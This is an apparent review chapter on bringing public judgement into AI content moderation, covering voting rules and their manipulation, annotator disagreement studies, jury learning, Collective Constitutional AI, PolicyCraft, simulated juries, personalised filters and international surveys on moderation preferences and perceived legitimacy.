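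The average and the median could differ greatly in a public vote on thresholds. Say 90 out of 100 people would accept four wrongful removals to prevent one missed violation, and an organised group of ten claims that it would accept a thousand. The average answer is 103.6, which implies a threshold just under 0.01, so the platform would remove almost anything its software rated slightly suspicious. The median is still four, which keeps the threshold at 0.2. But the median also ignores honest minorities. If ten people bore most of the harm from abuse, their answers would have no more effect than the organised group's.

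Voting on reasons encourages a different kind of lie. In the three-judge case, Judge 3 wants to keep the post but thinks its target is a protected group. If the judges vote on each condition separately, an honest yes on that condition helps get the post removed, so Judge 3 can keep the post up by answering no.

Paid annotators may have little reason to lie, since most don't know or care how a company will use their answers. A well-publicised vote on political speech would attract people who care about the result. Conitzer and colleagues note that manipulation can be harder when voters don't know the rule or each other's votes, but that organisers often can't count on this ignorance. Keeping the rule secret would also remove the openness that makes public control worth having. Community Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate corrections to posts, has to deal with manipulation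 in practice.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues propose adding an explicit voting step to AI training. Several people would rank the possible responses to a prompt, a stated rule would combine their rankings into one, and the model would learn from the result. In another version, a model would first predict how individual people would rate each response. For moderation, a jury could consider several thousand example posts and, for each one, rank the options of removing it, labelling it or leaving it alone. The public could then debate which rule to use, and researchers could rerun the process with a different rule to see which decisions changed.

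Some rules use chance. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which give each option a probability so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the result on average. In the vaccine example, the lottery would remove the posts 36% of the time, leave them alone 34% of the time and label them 30% of the time. If annotators' choices closely follow how strongly they feel, the lottery has the smallest worst-case loss in average satisfaction of any rule that uses only anonymous comparisons. The worst-case loss under the Borda count is at least about twice as large.

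A chatbot can give different answers to a controversial question without wronging anyone, but a platform that removed only one of two identical posts would struggle to justify this to the person who wrote it. The platform could avoid the problem by drawing lots once for each policy and applying the result to everyone until the next vote.

An and Du review attempts to train neural networks to act as voting rules. One study they cite found that networks could predict a rule's winners very accurately but still violate the principles that define the rule, especially on votes unlike those in their training data. Training the networks directly on the principles worked better but produced new rules that could differ considerably from familiar ones. For a public vote on moderation, a simple published formula has the advantage that anyone can recount the ballots.

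## Experiments in training models on public judgement

A voting rule combines people's judgements, but nobody can ask the public about millions of posts a day. Researchers have therefore trained models to predict what particular people would say about a post, and have given models rules that members of the public helped to write. Either approach could support a democratic process, but predicting people's opinions, even perfectly, does not confer the authority to decide for them.

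### How much annotators disagree

Older classifiers usually learned from the labels of a handful of annotators, combined by majority vote. Three studies from 2021, before language models took over much of this work, measured how much disagreement the vote hid.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest of these experiments, in which 17,280 Americans rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of 107,620 comments, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of them. This exaggerates everyday disagreement, because the researchers chose many comments of the kind that had divided people in a pilot. People agreed even less about why a comment was toxic. When all five considered a comment toxic, they chose identical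 categories, such as threat or insult, only 0.4% of the time. Such labels would be little help to a platform that has to tell an author which rule a post broke.

Some of the disagreement reflected people's experiences. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of online abuse. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority made a small difference, and conservatives and liberals hardly differed.

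Raters' politics matters more when the type of post is taken into account. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Conservatives tended to find anti-Black posts less toxic than liberals did, and posts in African American English more toxic. These tendencies could cancel out in an average over many kinds of comment. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive, a fairly strong correlation (−0.51). Race mattered much less, with average ratings of 3.85 out of 5 from Black participants and 3.59 from white participants.

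Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with toxicity scores from Perspective API. The API's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low. A website that used the API would have adopted this bias without choosing it.

People may also call a comment toxic without wanting it removed. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 30% of participants would never have removed a comment, and some of them had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". A classifier trained on toxicity ratings and used to delete posts would misrepresent these people's views even if it predicted their ratings perfectly.

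### What a majority vote erases

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimated how well a toxicity model could match the judgements of individual annotators. Its main measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random acceptable one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best models on a popular dataset from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, scored about 0.95 against majority labels but about 0.73 against the opinions of individual annotators.

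Annotators sometimes press the wrong button, so the researchers first had to separate mistakes from real disagreement. Some annotators had rated the same comment more than once, and the researchers used how often they contradicted themselves to estimate how many labels to discount. If six out of ten annotators called a comment toxic, for example, the researchers estimated that 54% of the labels reflected a settled view that it was toxic and 28% a settled view that it was not, and they discounted the other 18%.

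Gordon and colleagues then imagined a model that always predicted the majority's label. Even this model would match only 49% of the individual judgements that a comment was toxic, because about half of those judgements concerned comments that most annotators found acceptable. A more accurate classifier could not fix this, since the imagined one already made no errors by the usual standard. When the researchers applied the same method to a task with clearer answers, deciding which meaning a word had in a sentence, accuracy remained at 99.7%.

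An annotator who is outvoted may be right or wrong. One might have objected to ordinary criticism of a politician, while another might have been the only one to recognise a coded insult. Using only the majority label discards both judgements, so a developer who wants to tell them apart needs to know who disagreed and why.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that keeps track of individual annotators and requires someone to choose explicitly whose opinions count. Ordinary preference training, by contrast, amounts to a Borda count of annotators' preferences, which the developer may not realize.

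The system is trained on the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected. For each annotator, it combines the text of a comment with what it has learned about that person and the groups they belong to, and predicts the rating they would give, from 0 to 4. Film services use a similar method to predict how much each subscriber will like a film. Most annotators rated only about 20 comments, so the model bases its predictions partly on the ratings of people with similar rating patterns.

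A practitioner, such as the moderator of an online community, then specifies a jury. The jury usually has 12 seats, each of which can require one or more traits, such as "Black woman" or "conservative". The system randomly picks annotators with those traits, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this 100 times with different annotators and returns the result of the median jury, so a few unusual juries have little effect. It also reports how many of the juries would have reached the opposite verdict.

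The make-up of the jury can depend on the subject, so a practitioner might reserve more seats for women when a comment is about women's rights. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

Gordon and colleagues compared the predictions with people's ratings of comments the model had not been trained on. The table shows the average error in points on the 0–4 scale. The ordinary classifier makes the same prediction for everyone.

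| Annotators | Ordinary classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, and jury learning removed most of that gap. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual identities had an average error of 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

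The system's errors in predicting individual people's ratings partly cancel out when the ratings are averaged. For 550 comments that ten people had rated, its prediction of their average rating was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

The researchers also asked 18 moderators, most of them from Discord communities, to design juries for an imaginary platform in an online survey. Each moderator looked at sample comments and filled 12 seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members found in the dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the decisions an ordinary classifier would have made, mostly on comments that divided the original annotators more than usual.

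This figure, which the paper rounds to 14%, shows that the choice of method could matter a great deal. It doesn't show how much the choice of jurors matters on its own, because the comparison changed both the model and the jury. Running the jury model with the dataset's original mix of annotators would have separated the two effects. No platform used the juries' decisions, and the test comments came from a dataset with unusually many contested comments.

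### One caption and two juries

Suppose a platform uses jury learning on the Black woman's photograph of her friends, which has a reclaimed slur in its caption. The ratings in this example are invented. The model's predictions vary within each group but average 1.4 for white annotators, 0.5 for Black annotators, 1.0 for Hispanic annotators and 1.5 for Asian annotators. As in the tests by Gordon and colleagues, the system calls the caption toxic if the average is at least 1, or "slightly toxic".

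| | Average predicted rating | Seats on jury A | Seats on jury B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.4 | 9 | 4 |
| Black | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hispanic | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asian | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Jury's average | | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| Verdict | | Toxic | Not toxic |

Jury A has roughly the same racial mix as the original annotators, and half of jury B is Black. Replacing five white jurors with Black ones reverses the verdict. Replacing four would leave the average at exactly 1, which still counts as toxic.

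Individual juries of type B would differ. One might happen to include several Black annotators who dislike the word even among friends, and its average might be 1.2. If 35 of the 100 juries averaged 1 or above, the system would still return "not toxic", but a moderator would see that the decision was close and could review the caption by hand.

The verdict also depends on the threshold. Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as toxic only if its rating was at least 2 ("moderately toxic"). By that standard, both juries would keep the caption, so the argument over jury seats would make no difference. A platform that let the public choose the jurors but set the threshold itself would keep much of the control over the verdicts.

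### Predicted jurors and real people

A prediction based on someone's race, age and gender is no substitute for asking that person. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such traits predict people's judgements of text. The study trained Llama 3, a small open language model, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, covering questions such as how offensive, polite or safe a text was. For annotators with ratings in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions a little. Adding each annotator's ID number instead improved them much more, and combining the traits with the ID number made no substantial further difference.

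For people whose ratings the model had never seen, predictions that used the traits were no better than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the traits had helped mainly with annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data, which suggests that the model was using the combination to identify the person. This could also explain part of the benefit that Gordon and colleagues got from group information, since their system made predictions only about annotators in its training data. A newer or larger model might do better, but it could not use race to predict ratings if the two are unrelated.

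This evidence supports the decision to model individuals in jury learning, but it also limits what a platform can say about the result. If a jury has six Black members, they are six people who once rated some comments, and other Black users may have no reason to feel represented by them. Sap and colleagues found that people's beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their race did, so a practitioner who wants a range of opinions might do better to ask about beliefs.

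The annotators whose votes are predicted have also done much less than a real juror does. Kumar and colleagues paid them a dollar for a task that typically took 13 minutes. Their predicted votes could then count in millions of decisions without their hearing an argument, discussing a case or learning that they had been represented on a jury. Gordon and colleagues chose to leave out deliberation, and they acknowledge that annotators may not realise how much private information the system could reveal about them.

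A platform could close some of this gap by recruiting jurors who agree to the role. It could show them a sample of the votes the model cast for them and let them correct mistakes, change their minds or withdraw. The predictions would then work more like instructions to a proxy. But the jurors would have authorised only the use of their own votes, and someone else would still have to give the jury the right to decide.

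### The power to choose the jury

Whoever chooses the jurors has much of the power. A practitioner could exclude the people a rule affects most, or choose jurors with racist views and get a racist model. The feature that finds the smallest change to the jury needed to reverse a verdict is useful for checking how fragile a decision is, but it would also help someone trying to rig the jury.

Gordon and colleagues discuss these dangers. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders test other combinations. They compare the resulting arguments to the challenges American lawyers can bring when the other side excludes jurors for forbidden reasons. They also warn that a company might blame the jury for decisions that are the company's responsibility.

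Publishing the jury's composition would let critics contest it, but the company could ignore them. A stronger safeguard would be to have a citizens' board or a randomly selected panel set the composition before anyone saw the verdicts. The panel would still face a difficult choice. A jury that mirrors the American population would have one or two Black members out of twelve, so it could reproduce the problem with majority labels on reclaimed slurs. Reserving half the seats for Black people would give more weight to those who know those slurs best, but other users might reasonably ask who else deserves reserved seats.

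The moderators' choices in the experiment are weak evidence of how the public would choose, because all 18 moderators were under 35 and already had authority over other users. Gordon and colleagues also surveyed ordinary users about how legitimate a jury system would seem, but even very favourable answers wouldn't settle who should choose the jury.

### Principles written by the public

People can also influence a model by writing its rules. The best-known experiment is *Collective Constitutional AI*, a chatbot project begun in 2023 by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. They collected principles from about 1,000 Americans through Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The researchers selected statements with broad support, merged similar ones and reworded them as a "constitution".

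Anthropic then trained a model on this document using a method it calls Constitutional AI. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the written principles. Later in training, a model judges which of two answers fits the principles better, replacing some of the judgements human annotators would otherwise make. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and was about equally capable.

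The participants proposed the principles and voted on them, rather than only supplying data for a prediction. But the organisers chose the participants, edited the statements and decided how to use the result, which Anthropic had no obligation to adopt. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that the process included only people from the United States, although companies offer chatbots to people around the world.

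A similar process could produce principles for moderation, but people may support the same principle for incompatible reasons. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed how 1,500 people in an international survey said an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. Most of those who wanted it asked only for facts or accuracy, but others gave conflicting explanations of what they meant. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted unpopular knowledge without "censorship".

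A principle such as "remove false claims about health" might therefore win a large majority without resolving the main disagreement. People who trust expert consensus might want a post disputing a vaccine's safety removed, while people who distrust official experts might want it kept. In one of the conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked, a user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

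Respondents openly disagreed about restrictions on what a chatbot may say. Only 11% mentioned them, and of those, 65% were in favour, 23% were against and the rest had mixed feelings. Many people also set conditions, such as asking a chatbot to avoid abusive language unless the user requested it. People can express such a condition in a written rule, but not by choosing between two answers.

The answers were brief, came from English-speaking online workers and concerned chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to moderation. The answers were also hard to interpret. Two researchers who independently sorted a sample of them into values agreed only moderately (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A team that turns public comments into platform policy has to make similar interpretations, and can easily introduce its own views. It could reduce this risk by showing participants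 the finished wording and asking them to vote again.

### Rules that start from cases

Concrete cases can reveal disagreements that a general principle hides. For *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a website where community members discuss and vote on specific cases alongside the rules meant to cover them. If most people want to allow a case that the rule forbids, the rule needs rewording. If they split over the case, the disagreement is about values and better wording won't remove it.

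Suppose a forum proposes to ban all racial slurs. A member adds the case of the affectionate caption, and 85% of voters would allow it. Someone then proposes an exception for reclaimed words used among friends. Another member asks about a white user who repeats the same word to a Black friend, and voters split evenly. The forum now has a rule for the first case that most members can support, and its members know that the second needs more discussion.

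Kuo and colleagues tested PolicyCraft in two university courses, where students wrote rules on using generative AI in their coursework. Some students used PolicyCraft, and others used a similar site that did not organise the discussion around cases. The PolicyCraft groups produced rules with stronger support and more consensus, and their members found it easier to understand one another's views. Students and instructors then refined the rules, and the courses officially adopted them.

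This experiment is unusual because participants helped write rules that were adopted and applied to them. The instructors had the authority to put those rules into effect. But students on one course probably have much more in common than Facebook's users, and they can raise objections in class. A large platform would also have to choose which of many thousands of proposed cases to show people, and whoever made that choice could influence the rule.

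A language model would then have to apply the community's rule as its members intended, and Chance and Chang's tests on reclaimed slurs give some reason to doubt that it would. A community could check this by voting on 200 cases, putting 100 into the policy as examples and withholding the other 100 from the model. If the model's decisions matched the community's votes on only 70 of the withheld cases, members could look at the other 30 before deciding whether to use it.

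Testing a moderation model against a community's judgements measures how well it predicts them. If the members have agreed on an acceptable error rate and can withdraw the model when it exceeds that rate, they have also authorised its decisions within those limits. A company that ran the same test privately would learn how accurate the model is but would not have the members' authorisation.

### Language models in place of the public

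Recruiting people is slow and expensive. A platform could instead describe 500 imaginary citizens in prompts to a language model and get simulated opinions on a new rule within minutes.

Research on trials suggests that such a panel might be useful for rehearsal. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) introduces JuryBench, a set of controversial criminal cases and juror profiles for testing simulated juries. The simulated jurors held on to their early impressions, and their ideology or sympathy for the defendant affected their decisions. Psychologists have found similar tendencies in real jurors. The paper suggests that lawyers could use the system to rehearse a trial and revise their strategy, which doesn't require the simulated verdict to have any authority.

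A simulation that resembles human jurors in these general ways may still be an unreliable guide to what particular people want. When Orlikowski and colleagues told Llama 3 to answer as a person with a given age, race, gender and education, without training it on annotators' ratings, it predicted individual ratings poorly. Including these details helped only sometimes. Jury learning predicts the votes of real people whose past ratings someone can inspect, but there is nobody to ask whether an imaginary citizen's vote is right.

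JuryBench also leaves out the discussion in which real jurors try to reach a verdict, so it cannot substitute for deliberation. Its results may change when a company updates the underlying model. If simulated citizens voted on moderation rules, an update could change the outcome even though no real person had changed their mind.

Simulated citizens might help organisers find confusing questions or missing arguments before a real panel meets. If they voted in the panel's place, the company that trained the model behind them could influence both the rule and the simulated public judging it.

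### Filters and feeds for individual users

Predicting a person's judgements comes closest to giving them authority over moderation when the system makes decisions only for their own screen. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, choosing a separate Perspective threshold for each participant improved accuracy by 86% on average, compared with 22% when choosing one for each demographic group. Newer systems can learn a more detailed profile than a single threshold.

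*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which several copies of a language model play different roles. A manager reads a post and calls on up to three specialists, which assess it as a sociologist, linguist or psychologist might. If they disagree, the manager can call on another copy that imitates the user. A final copy combines the opinions and decides whether to hide the post.

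The user's profile has a separate threshold for each of ten features, such as insult, violence and dehumanisation. Suppose a user hides a post whose severity s on one feature is below their current threshold t. The new threshold is

(1 − α) × t + α × s,

where α determines how fast the system learns. It starts near 0.3 and falls to 0.1 after 100 ratings. After ten ratings, α is 0.28. If the user's threshold for violence is 0.6 and they hide a post with a severity of 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.3, or about 0.52.

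The published rule applies to every feature, so hiding a violent post that contains no insult also lowers the user's threshold for insults, from 0.6 to about 0.43 in this example. This is questionable because a user who objects to violence may not be sensitive to insults. Asking users why they hid a post would help.

Gajewska and colleagues tested the framework on existing ratings by 100 annotators. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and acceptable posts. A universal filter scored 61.8%, a single personalised model scored 74.5% and the full framework scored 81.5%. The advertised 32% improvement is the relative gain from 61.8 to 81.5. BERTweet, an older classifier that does not adjust for individual users, had scored 80.5% on the same dataset in another team's tests. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent benefit comes from comparing the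 framework with a weak universal filter.

The full framework caught 750 of the 752 posts that annotators considered hateful. It also hid 311 of the 950 they considered acceptable, or about a third. Gajewska and colleagues defend this by arguing that seeing harmful content is usually worse for a person than missing harmless content. Many users might agree, but the system is meant to follow individual preferences, and its designers have made this choice for everyone. A separate setting for how cautiously the system filters would let users choose for themselves.

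Users can authorise such a filter by switching it on, provided they can see what it hides and switch it off again. Their consent doesn't extend to removing posts for other people. Gajewska and colleagues propose that platforms keep control of a basic level of safety, partly so that targets of abuse don't have to do all the work of protecting themselves. They also suggest that users could subscribe to profiles maintained by civil society groups.

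Personal control can also apply to ranking. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label how strongly posts on X expressed 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, such as caring, achievement and novelty. Users gave each value a weight, and the system moved posts up or down their feeds accordingly.

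In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could generally tell the feed based on their values from X's usual one, though this was harder when they adjusted several values at once. The new order was almost unrelated to the old one, with an average correlation of 0.06 across 188 feeds. However, people who can recognise a feed may not want to keep it for a year, and someone who asks for more caring posts may still spend most of their time on the exciting ones.

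The same controls could set a common feed for a whole community. Members could vote on the weight for each value, and the platform could use the median. The software would work equally well with weights from any other source, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that companies or governments could also use the method to force their own values on people.

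## What surveys show about public preferences and trust

Jury learning predicts the ratings of paid annotators who judged a few comments each. Surveys can use nationally representative samples, so they can show more directly whether the public has a preference a platform could follow. They can also show whose decisions people would accept.

### What people want removed

The Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the University of Oxford surveyed about 13,500 people aged 16 to 69 in ten countries in October and November 2024. According to TUM's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025), 79% thought platforms should remove incitements to violence. The figure was 86% in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia and 63% in the United States. Overall, 17% thought users should be free to post offensive content criticising groups of people, compared with 29% in the United States.

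*Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that appears to come from the same survey. Each participant imagined a post attacking someone for their ethnic group, gender or sexual orientation. The post called for punishment and described the targets as "filthy animals", wording based on an example of a violation in X's guidelines. About 72% of participants would have removed the post or suspended the account, 21% preferred a warning label or reduced visibility, and 7% would have done nothing. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France.

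People within each country also disagreed. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from protecting free speech to preventing harm. In the United States and Sweden, people near the harm-prevention end were 30 percentage points more likely to want removal or suspension than people near the free-speech end. The gap was smaller in the other eight countries, but it appeared in all of them. Political ideology predicted preferences less reliably. People on the right were usually less willing to remove the post, but in South Africa and Slovakia ideology made no clear difference.

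Opinion is more divided on lawful content that may be false or harmful. YouGov asked about it in early 2025 for the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* (2025). *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025), which covers 48 markets, describes the public as split over whether platforms should remove more or less of this content. People in Britain and Germany were the most likely to say platforms remove too little. In the United States, people on the right thought platforms remove far too much, and people on the left thought the opposite. Nielsen (2025), in *2025 Digital News Report out*, emphasizes that a plurality in many countries wants more harmful or offensive content removed. The two descriptions are compatible because a plurality can be well short of half.

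Americans' support for restricting false or violent content online has recently fallen. Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025) compares a survey of 5,123 adults in February and March 2025 with one from 2023. The table shows the share who wanted the government or technology companies to restrict each kind of content, even if this limited freedom of information.

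| Who should restrict what | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government, false information | 55% | 51% |
| Companies, false information | 65% | 60% |
| Government, extremely violent content | 60% | 52% |
| Companies, extremely violent content | 71% | 58% |

Small majorities still favoured all four. But support for companies restricting violent content fell by 13 points in two years, so a platform that based its rules on a poll would need to repeat the poll regularly.

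### Who people think should be responsible

TUM also reports that 35% of people considered platforms mainly responsible for making social media safe, while 31% chose individual citizens and 30% chose governments. In Germany and France, 37% chose the government, compared with 14% in Slovakia. In Sweden, 39% chose individual citizens, compared with 17% in Germany. No option had majority support overall, and a worldwide rule about who is in charge would go against most people's first choice almost anywhere.

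However, being responsible for safety is different from having the right to write the rules. Someone who chose "platforms" may want Facebook to pay for the work but still object to its managers deciding what counts as hate speech. Someone who chose "citizens" may simply think people should behave better.

Answers about the government's role also seem to depend on who is in office. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Democrats who wanted the government to restrict false information fell from 70% to 58%. In four surveys since 2018, Pew Research Center found Democrats most supportive when Joe Biden was president and least supportive when Donald Trump was. Republican support dropped after Biden took office in 2021. Many Americans apparently share the fear that moderation could be captured, at least by the party they oppose. A law that gives the government power over moderation will remain in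 force under later governments, so the support it has in a single poll may not last.

### How the example changes the answer

*Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) appears to contradict the ten-country survey. Three of its four authors also worked on the later experiment by Theocharis and colleagues. Both experiments offered the same five responses: leave the post alone, label it, reduce its visibility, remove it or suspend the account.

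Their first study recruited 5,130 Americans through Prolific, an online panel, in 2022. Each participant read one post, usually about gay people, billionaires or a pickup driver with Christian bumper stickers. Some posts only criticised the target. Others were rude or intolerant, or threatened to punch the target in the face. Rudeness and intolerance each raised support for taking some action by about 19 percentage points compared with plain criticism, and a threat raised it by 42.

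Support for action also depended on the target. Averaged over the different kinds of attack, 58% wanted some action when the target was gay, 36% when the target was the Christian driver, and 21% when the target was a billionaire. Even when the post threatened the driver with violence, only about 8% would have removed it and 6% would have suspended the account.

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. When the post threatened gay people, nearly 25% of participants in the study by Pradel and colleagues chose removal and 27% chose suspension. The total of about 52% is close to the 56% of Americans who chose either option for the "filthy animals" post. Much of the remaining difference arises because most posts in the earlier study were milder and people in most of the other countries were stricter than Americans. The earlier study overrepresented Democrats, who are more likely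 to favour moderation, so a balanced sample would probably have shown even less demand for it.

A company could therefore commission an honest survey and get either result by choosing which post to ask about. A survey meant to guide a rule should ask about many posts, including plenty that the platform's classifier scores near its threshold. People's views on an open call for violence are weak evidence of their views on those borderline posts.

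### Harm, repeat offences and false claims

*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports a choice experiment with 2,564 Americans, run in late 2021 with quotas to match the sample to the population. The researchers randomly varied several details of each case to estimate how much each detail affected people's decisions.

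Each participant judged 16 cases in which an account had posted misinformation about an election, vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change. The cases varied in who ran the account, their political party, how many followers they had, whether the claim was completely false or only misleading, whether it was a first offence, and what harm had followed. Participants decided whether to remove the posts and whether to warn the account's owner, suspend the account temporarily or suspend it indefinitely.

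Participants chose removal in 58% of cases about climate change, 66% about vaccines, 69% about elections and 71% about the Holocaust. They chose to suspend accounts less often, in 35% to 51% of cases depending on the topic. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the most important details changed these choices.

| Change in the case | Effect on removal | Effect on suspension |
|---|---|---|
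| From climate change denial to Holocaust denial | +13 | +16 |
| From no harm to severe harm | +9 | +19 |
| From a first offence to a repeated one | +4 | +17 |

The account owner's identity, party and number of followers had little effect, and neither did whether a claim was false or misleading. People seemed to want heavier penalties for worse harm and for repeat offenders. A platform could write penalties like these into its policy fairly easily.

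Most Democrats chose removal on every topic, while Republicans were almost evenly split on three topics and mostly chose to leave climate change denial up. Holocaust denial was the only topic on which a majority of Democrats, independents and Republicans all favoured removal.

The experiment also shows how much the wording of a question matters. When Kozyreva and colleagues asked participants to choose between protecting free expression and preventing disinformation from spreading, 47% put free expression first. Yet across all the cases, participants chose to remove the posts much more often than to leave them up. Someone who supports free speech in general may still want to remove a specific lie about vaccines that has led to deaths.

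A platform can't use these results to decide where to set a threshold. The researchers told participants that the claims were false or misleading and described the harm that had followed, so participants didn't have to worry about removing something true. Moderators rarely know what harm a post will cause. A survey about thresholds would have to describe both wrongful removals and missed violations.

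### Whether people apply the same rule to their own side

Kozyreva and colleagues found that participants were no harsher towards accounts from the other party. The one exception was that independents were more likely to suspend Democrats' accounts. This is fairly reassuring, because a vote on moderation would become a contest over whom to silence if voters wanted strict rules only for their opponents.

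In their second study, Pradel and colleagues showed 3,734 Americans attacks on either a Democrat or a Republican. Participants' support for action depended much more on the attack's severity than on whether they shared the target's party. Democrats showed some sign of favouring their own side, but they were also about 6 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want action when the target was a Republican.

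Other researchers have found more bias. Theocharis and colleagues describe a study by Munzert and colleagues in which Americans were more tolerant of hateful speech from their own ideological side and more protective when it targeted their side. People may also show less loyalty when judging a hypothetical post with a party label than in a real dispute involving a politician they admire.

People who apply the same rule can reach different decisions because they disagree about facts. In a survey by Kozyreva and colleagues, 84% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Trump. If members of both parties sincerely applied a rule against false claims about elections, they would remove very different posts. Disagreement about facts doesn't seem to explain the whole party gap, though, because even among participants with accurate beliefs,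 Republicans were less willing than Democrats to act against misinformation.

### Small groups and strong feelings

National averages are a poor guide to the views of small groups. Theocharis and colleagues surveyed 1,290 Americans, so a group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 26 members in the sample. A percentage based on 26 people could easily be off by nearly 20 points in either direction. The post in their survey also avoided slurs and irony so that it would mean the same thing in every country. This was sensible for an international comparison, but the results therefore don't show how people would judge the Black woman's caption with its reclaimed slur.

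Simple percentages also leave out how strongly people feel. Researchers can partly solve both problems by recruiting extra members of the groups most affected and by asking everyone how much the outcome matters to them.

### Personal filters

The same experiments do not show how many people would be satisfied with a personal filter. Theocharis and colleagues offered the same five responses as Pradel and colleagues before them, and each response determines what happens to the post for everyone. Someone who wanted to avoid insults without stopping others from reading them could only leave the post alone or restrict it for everyone. Some people who chose removal may therefore have wanted only a better filter for themselves, and some who chose to do nothing might have used one.

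The 31% who told TUM that individual citizens are mainly responsible for safety may have been thinking of filters, but they could equally have had in mind reporting abuse, answering it or being more polite. A better test would offer respondents both filters and removal as options and vary who suffers the harm. It could show whether people want collective rules only where a filter cannot protect the victim.

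### Whose decisions people accept

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people's reactions to a decision depend on who makes it. The researchers recruited American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and obtained 93 usable responses. They used nine real posts on subjects such as vaccines and racism, nearly all chosen because an earlier group had been especially divided over whether to remove them.

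Each participant saw four decisions, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users. The researchers had chosen each outcome at random. After each decision, participants rated how much they agreed with five statements, including that the decision-maker was trustworthy and fair and should have the authority to decide. The combined score had a range of 20 points.

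The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. The sample was too small to establish any other differences between the four. At the end, participants compared the four directly, and some named more than one, so the columns don't all add up to 100%.

| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
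| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| User jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

About half the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, but a third considered it the least trustworthy, often because they thought software could not understand human language and context. Many who trusted it set conditions, such as fair design or a right to appeal to a person. The main worries about juries were that members would impose their own opinions (30%) and that nobody would vet them properly (26%).

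Agreement with the decision mattered much more than who made it. People who strongly agreed with an outcome gave ratings about 7.4 points higher than people who strongly disagreed, four times the gap between the experts and the algorithm. By these estimates, people would rate an algorithm that made the decision they wanted 5.6 points higher than an expert panel that made the opposite one. These results suggest that a well-designed process is unlikely to settle a divisive case. They also show why perceived legitimacy is different from a right to rule, since a company could improve its scores by always siding with the majority, however badly it treated everyone else.

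User juries did worse than expected. *Digital Juries* (2020), by Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang, had proposed them as groups of users who deliberate on a case like a court jury. Pan and colleagues, who include Zhang, expected juries to seem more legitimate than experts, partly because of that earlier study. But they point out that it had also found some resistance to being judged by other users.

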